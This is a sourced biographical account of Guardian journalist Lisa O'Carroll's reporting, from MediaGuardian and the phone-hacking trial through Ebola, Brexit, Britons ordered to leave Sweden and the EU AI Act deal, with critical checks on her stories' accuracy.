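# Lisa O'Carroll: her career at the Guardian, from media news to Brexit and the European Union

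## Early Guardian work: the media website, the phone-hacking trial and Ebola

Lisa O'Carroll is a journalist at the Guardian, the British daily newspaper. In the early 2000s she ran its media news website. A decade later she reported on the phone-hacking trial, in which former executives of a Sunday tabloid faced charges over intercepted voicemail, and on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. She later became the paper's Brexit correspondent and then covered the European Union, including its AI Act.

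There is no full independent biography of O'Carroll, so this account of her career relies on scattered sources. The trade press recorded one change of job. Broadcasters' pages give the post she held when she appeared, which helps mainly with the later years. The other sources are newspapers' author pages and syndicated articles, which one newspaper licenses from another and sometimes prints without the reporter's byline. The Mail & Guardian's *Lisa O'Carroll*, an author page at a South African weekly, attributes seven syndicated articles to her, and for some of them an outside organisation also noted the original Guardian byline. Bylines are good evidence of what she reported, but not of what she thought about it.

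### The media website

MediaGuardian was the Guardian's section on the media industry, and its website, mediaguardian.co.uk, began in 2000. The site "quickly established itself as the breaking news source for the media industry", according to *Janine Gibson*, the Online News Association's short biography of one of the people who launched it. Because of that connection, the description may overstate the site's success.

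Press Gazette, the trade title for British journalists, reported that Steve Busfield was taking over as editor of MediaGuardian from O'Carroll, who had "guided" the website "through its first five years". Busfield inherited a team of six reporters. The report is undated, but five years from 2000 suggests about 2005. That fits with Busfield's previous job as the Guardian's executive editor for business, which he had held since January 2004.

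Two other people have been credited with launching the site. *Janine Gibson named new editor of Guardian.co.uk*, an item on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, calls Gibson the "launch editor" of mediaguardian.co.uk. The Online News Association said only that she had become editor of MediaGuardian by 2000 and "helped launch" the website. Oliver's *Digital director Emily Bell to leave Guardian for US journalism school* calls Bell the site's "founder and editor in chief", and InPublishing, a magazine for publishers, also wrote that Bell set it up in 2000. Bell left the following year to run Guardian Unlimited, the newspaper's main website.

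These accounts can all be true if the three women worked at different levels. Gibson was still editor-in-chief of Media Guardian when the Guardian chose her to edit its main site. That was after September 2006, because Bell, her new boss, only became digital director that month. Busfield had probably been MediaGuardian's editor for a year or more by then. So the section could have an editor and an editor-in-chief at the same time, and O'Carroll may well have run the website's news day to day while Gibson oversaw the whole section.

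No source gives O'Carroll's starting date, so "first five years" may be a slight overstatement. If Gibson edited the website itself for its first months, O'Carroll would still have been in charge for most of those five years.

### The phone-hacking trial

O'Carroll continued to write about the media and the people who deal with it. The Mail & Guardian's list of her articles includes one on Eric Schmidt of Google, who called China "the most egregious" case of a country trying to control the internet, and another on Elizabeth Filkin, a former parliamentary standards commissioner who had warned about police officers drinking with reporters. By the autumn of 2013, the biggest media story in Britain was the phone-hacking trial.

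The News of the World, a Sunday tabloid in Rupert Murdoch's newspaper group, had once outsold every other paper in Britain. PBS's *Split Verdict in British Tabloid Phone-Hacking Trial* (2014) recounted that the phone-hacking scandal broke open in July 2011, when the Guardian reported that an investigator for the tabloid had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, an abducted teenager who was later found murdered. Murdoch's company closed the News of the World that same month. Police found more than 4,000 potential victims, according to Carter-Ruck, a law firm that acted for some of them.

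O'Carroll was therefore covering a trial that her own newspaper had done much to bring about. The court saw a 2011 email in which Rebekah Brooks, a former editor of the tabloid, called the Dowler reports a "proper Guardian, BBC, old Labour hit", according to the BBC's *Hacking trial*. The Guardian's role is relevant when reading its coverage, although English law leaves court reporters little room to take sides while a jury is sitting.

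O'Carroll wrote the Guardian's preview of the phone-hacking trial, dated 28 October 2013, the day the trial opened at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. She wrote that the case would run until the following Easter, but it lasted about two months longer. She was one of several Guardian reporters on the story. Caroline Davies profiled the judge and the lead prosecutor that week, and Nick Davies, the paper's special correspondent, followed the evidence in court.

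Eight people went on trial. Ian Edmondson, a former news editor, fell ill in December and dropped out, which left seven. The charges were these:

- Conspiracy to intercept voicemail messages between October 2000 and August 2006. Brooks, Andy Coulson (her former deputy, who succeeded her as editor and later worked for the prime minister, David Cameron) and the former managing editor Stuart Kuttner faced this charge.
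- Conspiracy to commit misconduct in public office, which here meant paying officials for information. Brooks faced this charge, as did Coulson and the former royal editor Clive Goodman. The case against the two men concerned royal phone directories, which prosecutors said a palace police officer had sold.
- Conspiracy to pervert the course of justice by hiding or destroying evidence. Prosecutors brought this against Brooks, her husband Charlie, her former assistant Cheryl Carter and Mark Hanna, the company's head of security.

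A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so the defendants' relationships with each other mattered. The prosecutor, Andrew Edis QC, told jurors they would have to ask how well the defendants knew and trusted each other. He therefore disclosed that Brooks and Coulson had had a secret affair for at least six years.

On 24 June 2014 the jury convicted Coulson of the voicemail conspiracy and cleared Brooks, Kuttner, Charlie Brooks, Carter and Hanna of all charges. It had still not agreed on the misconduct charges against Coulson and Goodman when Cameron publicly apologised for having employed Coulson. The defence promptly argued that the two men could no longer have a fair trial. According to Inforrm's *Phone Hacking Trial* (2014), a post on a media-law blog, the judge, Mr Justice Saunders, asked Downing Street for an explanation and was unhappy with the one he received, but refused to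 stop the case over the publicity. The eleven remaining jurors had deliberated for 43 hours and 52 minutes without reaching a verdict on those counts, and Saunders discharged them on 25 June. Five days later he announced a retrial for both men, which O'Carroll reported for the Guardian.

Five others had pleaded guilty to phone hacking before the verdicts: the private investigator Glenn Mulcaire and the journalists Greg Miskiw, Neville Thurlbeck, James Weatherup and Dan Evans. On 4 July Saunders jailed Coulson for 18 months, and Thurlbeck and Miskiw for six months each. Mulcaire and Weatherup got suspended sentences and 200 hours of community service. Carter-Ruck quoted the judge's view that Coulson had known about the hacking and "encouraged it when he should have stopped it". Edmondson recovered, changed his plea to guilty in October and went to prison for eight months.

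O'Carroll was apparently outside the court on the day of those sentences. Press Reform's *Phone-hacking Trial* (2014), a blog post that gathered reactions, credits her with a photograph of Miskiw arriving. A picture credit on a blog is weak evidence, but there is no obvious reason to invent one.

At the phone-hacking trial, the court gave the press only 12 seats in the courtroom and about 40 in an annex, where reporters watched the proceedings from a distance, according to Chakelian's *Why and how Peter Jukes live-tweeted the entire phonehacking trial* (2014). Jukes, a screenwriter and freelance journalist, got the last annex ticket after Nick Davies told him he needed one. It is unknown whether O'Carroll had one of the 12 courtroom seats.

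Saunders also let reporters tweet the whole trial live, which Jukes had not expected in a criminal case. This changed the pace of work for everyone there. Jukes told Chakelian that he had reported the news of the affair 16 seconds before Davies.

Publishing that fast risked contempt of court. Under the strict liability rule, a publisher who creates a serious risk of prejudice to a live trial can be in contempt even without intending harm. Turvill (2014), in *‘My Lord, there’s been a tweet’*, described how often the question came up. Brooks's lawyers gave the judge ring binders of hostile tweets every week, and her barrister spent two days arguing that press coverage had made a fair trial impossible. The court referred two magazines to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser: Private Eye for a Halloween cover that mocked Brooks as a witch, and GQ for an article by the American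 columnist Michael Wolff. Jukes estimated that legal argument took up a third of the trial, and he could reveal some of these disputes only after it ended. A daily reporter such as O'Carroll would have known a fair amount that she could not yet publish.

### Ebola and Sierra Leone

On 19 August 2014, less than seven weeks after the sentencing, the Guardian published a report by O'Carroll in which Brice de la Vigne, operations director of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), criticised Western governments over Ebola, a virus that causes an often fatal fever. He had just returned from Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, where the virus was spreading. The death toll had passed 1,200. "Globally, the response of the international community is almost zero," he said, and he complained that Western leaders were busy with their own countries' safety.

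The Mail & Guardian's *‘Almost zero’ response to Ebola from Western leaders* (2014) reprinted the story two days later, with accounts from people working in Sierra Leone. Gabriel Fitzpatrick, a doctor at MSF's field hospital in Kailahun, said Ebola had killed a family of nine after the grandmother caught it. He also said nobody was doing contact tracing, which means finding and monitoring the people a patient may have infected. Sinead Walsh, who worked on the president's Ebola task force, said more than a million people were in quarantine in Kailahun and neighbouring Kenema.

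KFF, a health-policy nonprofit that used to publish a daily news digest, quoted the opening of the Guardian story and named O'Carroll as its author. The South African version credits both the Guardian and the news agency AFP. Its long closing passage, on a drug trial in monkeys, is almost certainly AFP's, because O'Carroll's report came out on the Tuesday and researchers didn't announce the trial until the Wednesday.

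By December governments had begun to respond, but MSF now complained that they had concentrated on building treatment centres and left local people and charities to staff them. Joanne Liu, the charity's international president, warned of a "double failure", because the response had started slowly and then did not fit the need. The same phrase appears in the title of MSF's own statement, *International Ebola response slow and piecemeal, risks becoming a ‘double failure’*, which supports the core of the story.

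The Mail & Guardian's *Response lags behind rapid shifts in Ebola, says MSF* (2014), which the newspaper's author page attributes to O'Carroll, reported both the charity's claims and a more hopeful view from the World Health Organization (WHO), without settling who was right about the trend. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, spoke of "a real slowdown in the spread of new cases" in Sierra Leone, which had 5,978 confirmed cases. MSF called the situation there "far from under control". In Guinea, the November caseload was 25% higher than October's, and 17 of the 33 prefectures had reported cases within three weeks. Some patients in Liberia had to travel up to 12 hours by road to reach a laboratory and a care centre.

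In February 2015 O'Carroll reported on an audit of Sierra Leone's Ebola funds. The national auditor had examined 84 billion leones that the government set aside for Ebola between May and October 2014, most of it from taxes and from donors inside the country. Almost a third had no proper paperwork. The auditors thought that the losses may have slowed the response and led to deaths. KFF's *Sierra Leone Failed To Fully Account For Allocated Ebola Funds, Audit Shows* names O'Carroll as the author of the Guardian's report of 16 February. The German broadcaster DW had covered the audit two days earlier in *Sierra Leone loses track of Ebola funds* (2015). Inter Press Service, a news agency, drew on what it called an "extensive examination" by the Guardian, and put the questionable spending at $5.75 million out of $19.32 million.

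A follow-up published in South Africa on 19 February reported that Sierra Leone's anticorruption commission had called on 40 people to produce documents, including the country's chief nursing officer and a former permanent secretary at the health ministry. The auditor said that Charles Mambu, the head of a health coalition, had received six cheques in his own name instead of the organisation's.

The Mail & Guardian's *Sierra Leone probes alleged misuse of Ebola funds* (2015) wrongly converts the 84 billion leones to about R21 million. DW gave the sum as $19.5 million, which was well over R200 million at a little under 12 rand to the dollar, so the rand figure is about a tenth of what it should be. The error is more likely to have been made in Johannesburg than in O'Carroll's copy, because only South African readers would have needed the conversion.

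Her last story on the list also came from Sierra Leone but was not about Ebola. *Sierra Leone villagers sue mining company in London high court*, which the Guardian published on 29 November 2015, was about 142 people seeking compensation from African Minerals, an iron-ore company whose shares had once traded in London. They accused it of complicity in false imprisonment, assault, trespass and theft during two incidents near its mine at Bumbuna, in 2010 and 2012.

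The Mail & Guardian's *Violated villagers in Sierra Leone fight mining giant* (2015) gave a fuller account on 2 December. Kadiatu Koroma, a 25-year-old claimant, said that villagers had set up a roadblock in 2010 to keep the company's trucks off their planted fields, and that police had then opened fire. In her court papers she described a beating, a rape and a miscarriage. In 2012 police used live ammunition during a protest over pay, killing a 24-year-old woman and wounding eight people. The company denied liability, arguing that it was not responsible for the police's actions and that British courts had no jurisdiction over events in Sierra Leone.

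Africa Confidential's *Chinese inherit law suit* (2015) separately reported the same number of claimants and the hearing of 30 November, which supports the outline of O'Carroll's story. Despite the argument about jurisdiction, the case went to the High Court, which later heard witnesses in Freetown, the Sierra Leonean capital, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sierra Leone villagers recount abuse in UK mining firm case*. This was believed to be the court's first hearing overseas. Leigh Day's *African Minerals Limited* (2018) reports compensation for more than 100 of the claims, but Leigh Day was the villagers' own law firm, and compensation does not mean that a court found the company liable.

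## Reporting Brexit, the Irish border and citizens' rights

By March 2017, nine months after the UK voted to leave the European Union, O'Carroll was writing about Brexit. European Sources Online's *O'Carroll, Lisa*, a Cardiff-based archive page, has two entries for her from that spring. The first, which she shared with her colleague Anushka Asthana, groups several headlines about the bill that allowed Theresa May, then prime minister, to give formal notice of leaving. One headline concerned an attempt in the House of Lords to protect EU citizens living in Britain, but it is unclear which stories O'Carroll worked on. The second, from 3 May, covers a union's warning that Brexit could wipe out Welsh farming.

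Neither entry gives her job title. Radio New Zealand, a public broadcaster, introduced her as the Guardian's Brexit correspondent in January 2019, so she held the post by then.

### Brexit correspondent

RNZ interviewed O'Carroll on air at least five times in 2019, usually just before or after a big vote in Parliament. Only the first interview, on 13 January, survives in writing at any length, in RNZ's *Theresa May at odds with Parliament as Brexit vote approaches* (2019). Two days later MPs were due to vote on the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty that set the terms of the UK's exit, including the rights of citizens already living abroad. May had put the vote off in December because she was going to lose it. O'Carroll still expected May to lose, though by less than she would have a month earlier, a comparison that can't be checked because the December vote was never held. MPs rejected the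 deal by 230 votes, a record defeat for a British government.

O'Carroll also explained that if May lost, the prime minister would now have three days instead of 21 to come back with another plan. MPs had forced this change on the government that week, in one of two defeats on consecutive days that PBS's *UK lawmakers clash over Prime Minister Theresa May's Brexit deal* called symbolic setbacks. But a shorter deadline couldn't produce a majority for any plan. "We don't know what the alternative is and that's a massive challenge," O'Carroll said. She said some MPs would accept job losses and years of economic pain to leave the EU, and were not going to change their minds. Jaguar Land Rover had just announced large redundancies, partly because of Brexit, with no visible effect on Westminster.

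O'Carroll had travelled around the UK talking to people about Brexit, and she told RNZ that the referendum had really been about neglect and austerity outside London, an idea she credited to a fellow panellist. RNZ also reported her as saying that it was the right time to ask the leave-or-remain question again. But in the words RNZ quoted, she was describing what supporters of a second referendum argued, so the quote is weak evidence that she wanted one herself.

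For the other four broadcasts there are only short announcements. According to RNZ, on 31 March she discussed the third rejection of May's deal, by 58 votes, and May's hope of holding a fourth vote. A week later she discussed May's written offer to the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, which RNZ said some commentators saw as a trap. On 1 September RNZ asked her about the move by Boris Johnson, by then prime minister, to suspend Parliament, while judges were still considering whether he could.

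The last one, on 20 October, was RNZ's *Boris Johnson's Brexit deal hanging in the balance* (2019), where she is now listed as "Brexit correspondent and senior reporter". The blurb describes talks with the EU that never produced a deal, although Johnson had reached one three days earlier. RNZ's list of her appearances gives the actual occasion, a rare Saturday sitting at which MPs voted to delay Brexit.

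The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. Most EU rules continued to apply until the end of that year, during a transition period meant for negotiating a trade deal. In November, with no deal agreed, the Guardian revealed a confidential Cabinet Office paper about what might happen when the transition ended. Given her post, O'Carroll probably worked on the Guardian's coverage, but the evidence is poor. In a blog's copy of the first report, Graham-Harrison's *UK facing risk of 'systemic economic crisis', official paper says* (2020), the byline breaks off after "Emma Graham-Harrison and".

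The paper was marked "official sensitive" and dated September. It covered 20 areas of national life, according to FXStreet's *Official briefing* (2020), a summary on a financial news site. It described a winter in which severe flooding, pandemic flu, another new infectious disease and coordinated strikes all arrived around the end of the transition. Supply chains would be disrupted, and companies had already used up the stockpiles they built in late 2019, according to the campaign group Best for Britain's *UK faces 'systemic economic risk', according to secret Cabinet Office doc*. The MJ, a local government magazine, highlighted a warning that councils were too worn down by 2020 to get their trading standards and other regulatory services ready for 1 January.

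Officials had written this as a "reasonable worst case", which gives everyone the same bad but plausible situation to plan against. A reader who saw only the headline about a systemic economic crisis could easily mistake it for a prediction.

Nobody has publicly identified who leaked the paper, but it is probably official, because a second journalist obtained what seems to be the same document. The Spectator's *Inside the no-deal reasonable worst case scenario* (2020), published on 7 December, describes 34 pages of planning assumptions, also written in September. A government source confirmed to the magazine that officials were still using them, and called them "not a forecast". The UK and the EU agreed a trade deal on 24 December, so the no-deal assumptions were never tested.

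### The Irish border

Many of the MPs who kept rejecting May's deal objected to its terms for the border between Northern Ireland, which is part of the UK, and the Republic of Ireland, which is in the EU.

The EU's customs union and single market had kept that border free of checks on goods. Members of the customs union charge no tariffs on each other's goods and the same tariffs on goods from elsewhere. Members of the single market follow common rules on matters such as product safety and animal health. A tanker of milk could therefore cross from Northern Ireland into the Republic without anyone needing to check whether duty was due or the milk met the standards. Once the UK left both, tariffs and standards could differ on the two sides, and the EU would want to check goods coming in.

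An RTÉ correspondent in Brussels, writing for the broadcasting conference News Xchange, recalled that this risk became very real in the autumn of 2016, after May's "Brexit means Brexit" speech to her party. The new barriers would have to go on the land border or somewhere else, and a lot of trade depended on where they went. Farmers sent pigs north and lambs south for slaughter, and tens of millions of litres of milk crossed the border for processing.

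Putting the checks on the land border was politically dangerous. About 3,500 people had died in the Northern Ireland conflict, and the border had been full of army checkpoints. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended the violence, and the checkpoints came down. New customs posts would have given armed groups a target and angered nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The obvious alternative was to put the checks in the Irish Sea, but unionists objected just as strongly to checks between two parts of the UK. May needed the votes of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) to govern. The party had already blocked one provisional deal over the border, RNZ noted, citing the BBC.

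May's answer was the backstop, a fallback if the two sides found no better solution. The whole UK would stay in a customs union with the EU, and Northern Ireland would also follow many single market rules for goods. RNZ reported that May had at one stage proposed a backstop lasting about a year. The final version had no end date, and the UK could not leave it without the EU's consent, so Brexit supporters feared that it would be permanent. By December 2018, more than 100 Conservative MPs had signalled that they would vote against the deal, according to PoliticsHome's *Theresa May rejects Cabinet calls to delay Commons vote on Brexit deal*. May insisted that the backstop was "not automatic", because there would be a choice to make first, but this did not win them over. In February she was still trying to get the EU to change it, as Piper and Davey reported in *Britain's PM May could face another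 Brexit defeat in parliament* (2019).

O'Carroll's January interview was about the first vote on this arrangement, although RNZ quoted nothing from her on the backstop itself.

Government planners expected a hard border in Ireland if the UK left the EU without a deal, according to papers that the Sunday Times obtained and PoliticsHome's *Leaked Whitehall dossier reveals fuel shortages and Irish hard border 'likely'* (2019) summarised. Johnson's first proposal, in early October 2019, involved new customs checks on goods crossing the Irish border, an idea the EU had already rejected in principle, according to RNZ's *UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson's proposes a Brexit compromise* (2019).

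Two weeks later he accepted the Northern Ireland Protocol, the part of the Withdrawal Agreement that kept the land border open by placing checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. Northern Ireland formally stayed in the UK's customs territory but applied EU customs procedures and many EU rules for goods. MPs considered this deal on the Saturday before O'Carroll's October interview.

The Windsor Framework, which Rishi Sunak's government agreed with the EU in February 2023, reduced paperwork and checks at the sea border for goods that will stay in Northern Ireland. These goods can use a "green lane", while goods that may travel on to the Republic go through a "red lane" with the full process. The checks still take place in the same location.

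O'Carroll was still covering the arrangement in 2026. In June she reported on a new EU customs charge of €3 on small parcels, according to the apparently automated summaries of her work on Journalist.net, a database of reporters. The charge also applies in Northern Ireland, while the UK plans its own duties on small parcels from 2028. In August she interviewed Hamish Falconer, Andy Burnham's new minister for post-Brexit negotiations. The UK's decisions to leave the single market and the customs union had created the border problem, and Falconer still ruled out rejoining either, though he wanted closer relations with the EU.

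In July 2026 she reported on concerns that a government led by Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, could break up the United Kingdom. Politicians in Ireland, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales told her that such a government might push for a harder break with the EU and leave the European Convention on Human Rights. Leaving the convention would matter greatly in Belfast and Dublin because the Good Friday Agreement relies on it. Both unionists and nationalists worried about being rushed into a referendum on Irish unity, and senior figures called for planning to start early. They also thought that English nationalism could push Scotland and eventually Wales towards leaving the UK.

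This report relies only on Journalist.net's summary of the article, which is a better guide to its subject than to its exact words. The leaders' fears collected in the article are little guide to how likely the feared outcomes are, and many of the people quoted had their own reasons to warn voters about Farage.

### Britons told to leave Sweden

The Withdrawal Agreement was also supposed to protect Britons living in an EU country when the transition ended. Each country could either recognise their rights automatically or require them to apply. Sweden required them to apply by 31 December 2021. Under the agreement, the authorities must consider all the circumstances of a late application and accept it if the person had "reasonable grounds" for missing the deadline.

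The argument is over what counts as reasonable. The Swedish Migration Agency's *You want to apply Residence status as a British citizen* allows late applications only in exceptional cases and requires a written explanation of what prevented the person from applying on time. The agency doesn't accept ignorance of the requirement alone as a reason, according to *Sweden has ordered thousands of Britons to leave* in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France.

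In August 2026 O'Carroll reported on Joyce Thomas, a 78-year-old widow and former nurse who had lived in Sweden for 21 years. Times of Suriname's *Britse weduwe (78) moet Zweden vanwege Brexit na 21 jaar verlaten* reports that Thomas and her husband, Gwynne, found out in 2022 that they should have applied to stay. He handled the paperwork, so she assumed he had applied, but after he died in 2023 she learned that he had not. Sweden's migration agency refused her application in 2024 because it saw no reasonable grounds for the delay. It also refused a second application under ordinary Swedish immigration law. She appealed with the help of lawyers working for free, who argued that removing her would be disproportionate given her age and ties to the country.

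It's a hard case for the agency's rule. For the first few months Thomas didn't know, and after that she trusted her husband. Vittoria Beijer, an EU lawyer, told The Local, a news site for English speakers in Sweden, that although ignorance of the law is traditionally no excuse, she thought this situation was different because the agency could easily have written to British residents.

One of the two main figures in O'Carroll's reports was Sweden's refusal rate of 27.5% for 2024. Löfgren (2026), in *Swedish government considers U-turn on 'Denmark solution' for rejected Brexit Brits*, gives the same rate, against an EU average of 4%, but presents it as the share of all British applications. Other figures suggest a lower overall rate. Sweden had received 14,100 applications by the end of 2023, according to The Connexion, and had refused 2,286 by 12 February 2024, according to The Local, which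 is about 16%. The 27.5% may therefore cover only decisions made in 2024, or count some other outcomes as refusals. Sweden is far stricter than the EU average on either figure.

Of the 2,286 people refused, only 489 had missed the deadline. Another 623 had applied on time but, in the agency's view, did not meet the conditions for residence under EU law, and the rest were refused for other or unknown reasons. The Local's *In stats* (2024) gives a slightly different count, with 1,607 of 2,096 rejected applicants meeting the deadline. The cases that made headlines in 2026, such as Thomas's, mostly involved late applications, so newspaper readers could misunderstand why Sweden refused so many people.

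Her other figure, about 2,500 orders to leave, is well supported. Notizie Geopolitiche's *La Svezia guida le espulsioni dei britannici dopo la Brexit* (2026) gives 2,490 for 2021 to 2025, a third of the 7,500 orders issued to Britons across the EU. The Connexion reported that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the total at 2,585 by mid-2026. But the newspaper cautioned that such figures probably also include people who arrived after Brexit on ordinary visas and people considered a security risk. The summary of O'Carroll's article is therefore too broad in describing all the orders as "Brexit-related".

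An order to leave is also different from a deportation. On 5 September O'Carroll reported, in *Sweden confirms 458 Britons have been deported or forcibly removed since Brexit* (2026), that the number of forced removals had never been public before. Löfgren credited the Guardian with getting the figure from the Migration Agency. Eurostat's figure for Britons returned from Sweden is much higher, at 1,655 for 2021 to 2025, presumably because it includes people who obeyed an order to leave without police involvement.

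Sweden had faced similar criticism before. Kathleen Poole, a bedbound woman with Alzheimer's, had lived there for nearly two decades when the authorities told her family in 2022 that they would deport her, as the BBC's *Grandmother with Alzheimer's faces deportation from Sweden* reported. They suspended the deportation the following spring while waiting for medical documents, but did not cancel the decision, according to The Local's *Sweden puts deportation of British woman with Alzheimer's on hold* (2023).

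Pressure on Sweden increased in 2026. On 19 August the Swedish justice ministry gave the Migration Agency about a day to explain what it had done for vulnerable Britons, because the European Commission was asking, according to internal emails reported in The Local's *EU probed Sweden over deportations of vulnerable Britons* (2026). The migration minister, Johan Forssell, at first defended the removals, saying in O'Carroll's *Swedish minister defends strict post-Brexit removals of Britons* (2026), published on 2 September, that Sweden had "fulfilled its commitments".

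A week later he was considering Denmark's solution, which was to reopen applications until the end of 2023. At least 350 Britons there had missed the deadline, and the authorities had failed to send some reminder letters because of a technical error. Forssell still argued that people who ignored several reminders bore some responsibility. Löfgren called that claim false, since Sweden had published information but never contacted Britons directly.

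Swedish authorities issued another order in October, telling Simon Montgomery, a British photographer with a 16-month-old son in the country, to leave because they judged that the state's interest in regulated immigration outweighed his family's interests, according to Novinky's *Švédsko nařídilo deportaci Brita, který tam má šestnáctiměsíčního syna*.

In a written answer on 16 November, published in UK Parliament's *Sweden* (2026), a minister said the British government still had "concerns about Sweden's implementation of citizens' rights provisions". She welcomed Sweden's recent commitment to look at the problem again, but Sweden had not yet formed a new government after its election.

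## Covering the European Union: the AI Act and trade

By December 2023 O'Carroll was reporting on EU laws unrelated to Brexit. No source gives a date for a move to Brussels or a job title she held there. Her colleague Jennifer Rankin held the title "Brussels correspondent". Rankin's speaker page at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, lists her in that post from January 2016, and a copy of her Bluesky profile with posts from 2025 still gives the same title. O'Carroll therefore probably worked alongside Rankin rather than replacing her.

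The best-documented example of O'Carroll's EU reporting is her story on the deal over the EU AI Act, the regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Irish Times' *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* credits only the Guardian, but a headline index names O'Carroll as the author. The Irish Times version calls people "Mr", which the Guardian doesn't do, so the Irish Times edited the story at least lightly, and any single phrase may not be hers.

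The story mentions a press conference held after midnight in Brussels. This is only weak evidence that she was there, because the EU streams its press conferences online. One quotation still contains a hashtag and presumably came from social media.

### The AI Act deal

The European Commission proposes EU laws, but most of them need the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Parliament and the Council each settle a position, then negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors to agree on one text. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that people in Brussels call this a "trilogue". The result is a political agreement, but lawyers and officials still have to finish the text, and Parliament and the Council have to vote on it.

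The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Radel-Cormann (2024), in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The Commission wrote its proposal before most people had heard of systems like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Parliament then added strict rules for models that can do many kinds of task, which negotiators called foundation models and the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

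Those rules nearly stopped the law from passing. Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor of the EU news site Euractiv, had followed the Act since it was proposed. The day after the talks ended, he told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that France and Germany were sceptical because their start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, were trying to compete with the American companies. One of Mistral's co-founders was a former French secretary of state with direct access to President Macron. Bertuzzi considered this the most powerful kind of lobbying in Brussels, because it shaped a national government's position.

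O'Carroll wrote that the final negotiation took 37 hours, the figure Breton gave. Bertuzzi put it at 36 hours over three days, and Hendrix understood that one session had lasted at least 22 hours. Breton told reporters that 100 people had been in the room.

She also warned that officials had given few details of what the law would contain. Bertuzzi had seen some working texts, but no consolidated version existed, and for some articles the negotiators had not agreed on any wording. Some of his sources were too exhausted to remember what they had discussed 12 hours earlier. Reporters covering the deal that night had to rely heavily on what the negotiators chose to tell them.

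O'Carroll quoted four people by name, all of whom had helped make the deal. They were Breton, the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and the Spanish minister Carme Artigas, who had steered the talks. Artigas said that France and Germany supported the text. Bertuzzi was less certain, because ministers from both countries had said that week that the text was not ready, and he saw a small chance that they could still derail it. Artigas turned out to be right, as the member states endorsed the text unanimously in February 2024.

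O'Carroll quoted no critics. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepted in its response, *EU AI Act*, that negotiators had won "some fundamental rights protections" but judged that the Act as a whole had not put people's rights first. Bertuzzi described several concessions, none of them mentioned in O'Carroll's story, that help to explain EDRi's disappointment. The Act had a broad exemption for national security, which also covered military contractors. Police could skip the rule that two people must review certain high-risk decisions if their government thought the rule disproportionate. Public bodies would have to list their high-risk systems in a public database, but police and migration authorities could use a section closed to the public.

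O'Carroll wrote that the deal put the EU ahead of the United States, China and the UK in regulating AI. Bertuzzi called it the first AI law in the Western world and added that China already had rules. The law can therefore be called the world's first only with the qualifier "comprehensive", which O'Carroll included.

### Police surveillance

Governments fought hardest over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with those of people police are looking for. O'Carroll reported that Parliament had secured a ban on real-time surveillance and biometric technologies, with three exceptions for police: an unexpected terrorist threat, a search for victims and the prosecution of serious crime.

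The final law is close to this. Article 5 allows live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in a list of crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years.

O'Carroll's description of the ban also misleadingly included emotion recognition, which tries to infer feelings from a face or a voice. The Act treats police use of it as high-risk but doesn't ban it, whereas her story suggested that police could use it only in three kinds of emergency. Bertuzzi said that Parliament had wanted to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, but governments resisted, and the ban survived only for work and education. Even there, a system that stops drivers from falling asleep is allowed.

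O'Carroll's account of predictive policing contradicts itself. She wrote that MEPs had secured a guarantee that "independent authorities" would have to give permission for it, but then quoted Tudorache saying that they had achieved a ban. Tudorache was closer, because the Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, and no authority can permit such predictions. According to Bertuzzi, police can still analyse aggregate data, for instance to see where burglaries are increasing.

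The Act requires permission from a court or an independent authority for live facial recognition, so the guarantee in the story seems to apply to that technology instead. Benifei may have been unclear, or O'Carroll may have misunderstood him, and she couldn't check because no text was available.

Bertuzzi raised another problem that O'Carroll did not mention. If the strict rules covered only live use, police could record a crowd for a minute, search the recording and avoid the safeguards. The final law partly closes this gap. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to look for a suspect generally need authorisation, but can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start.

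### The computing threshold

O'Carroll made two mistakes about the rules for powerful models. She wrote that the amount of computing used to train a system now defined the Act's "highest risk category", and she gave the unit as "floating point operations per second".

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ of these steps in total, Article 51 of the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale across the EU.

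A rate measures something else. A leading AI chip in 2023 could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them working at full speed would do 10¹⁸. To reach the threshold they would need:

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

With 10,000 chips the rate would be ten times higher and the job would take less than 12 days. Both models would have the same total, so the law would treat them the same way. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations per second, a developer would have to run ten billion of these chips at once to reach it. O'Carroll's sources told her that one existing model, GPT-4, met the new definition, so they must have meant a total.

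The mistake is common because people write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. O'Carroll's story gives no figure for the threshold, so readers could not have noticed the error. Her sources' claim about GPT-4 is also hard to check, because OpenAI has not published how much computing the model took. Many later models have passed the threshold.

Her mistake about the risk category matters more to anyone working out which rules apply to them. The Act's high-risk tier depends on what a system is for. Bertuzzi gave the examples of choosing job candidates and helping to administer justice. A small program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if its training took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

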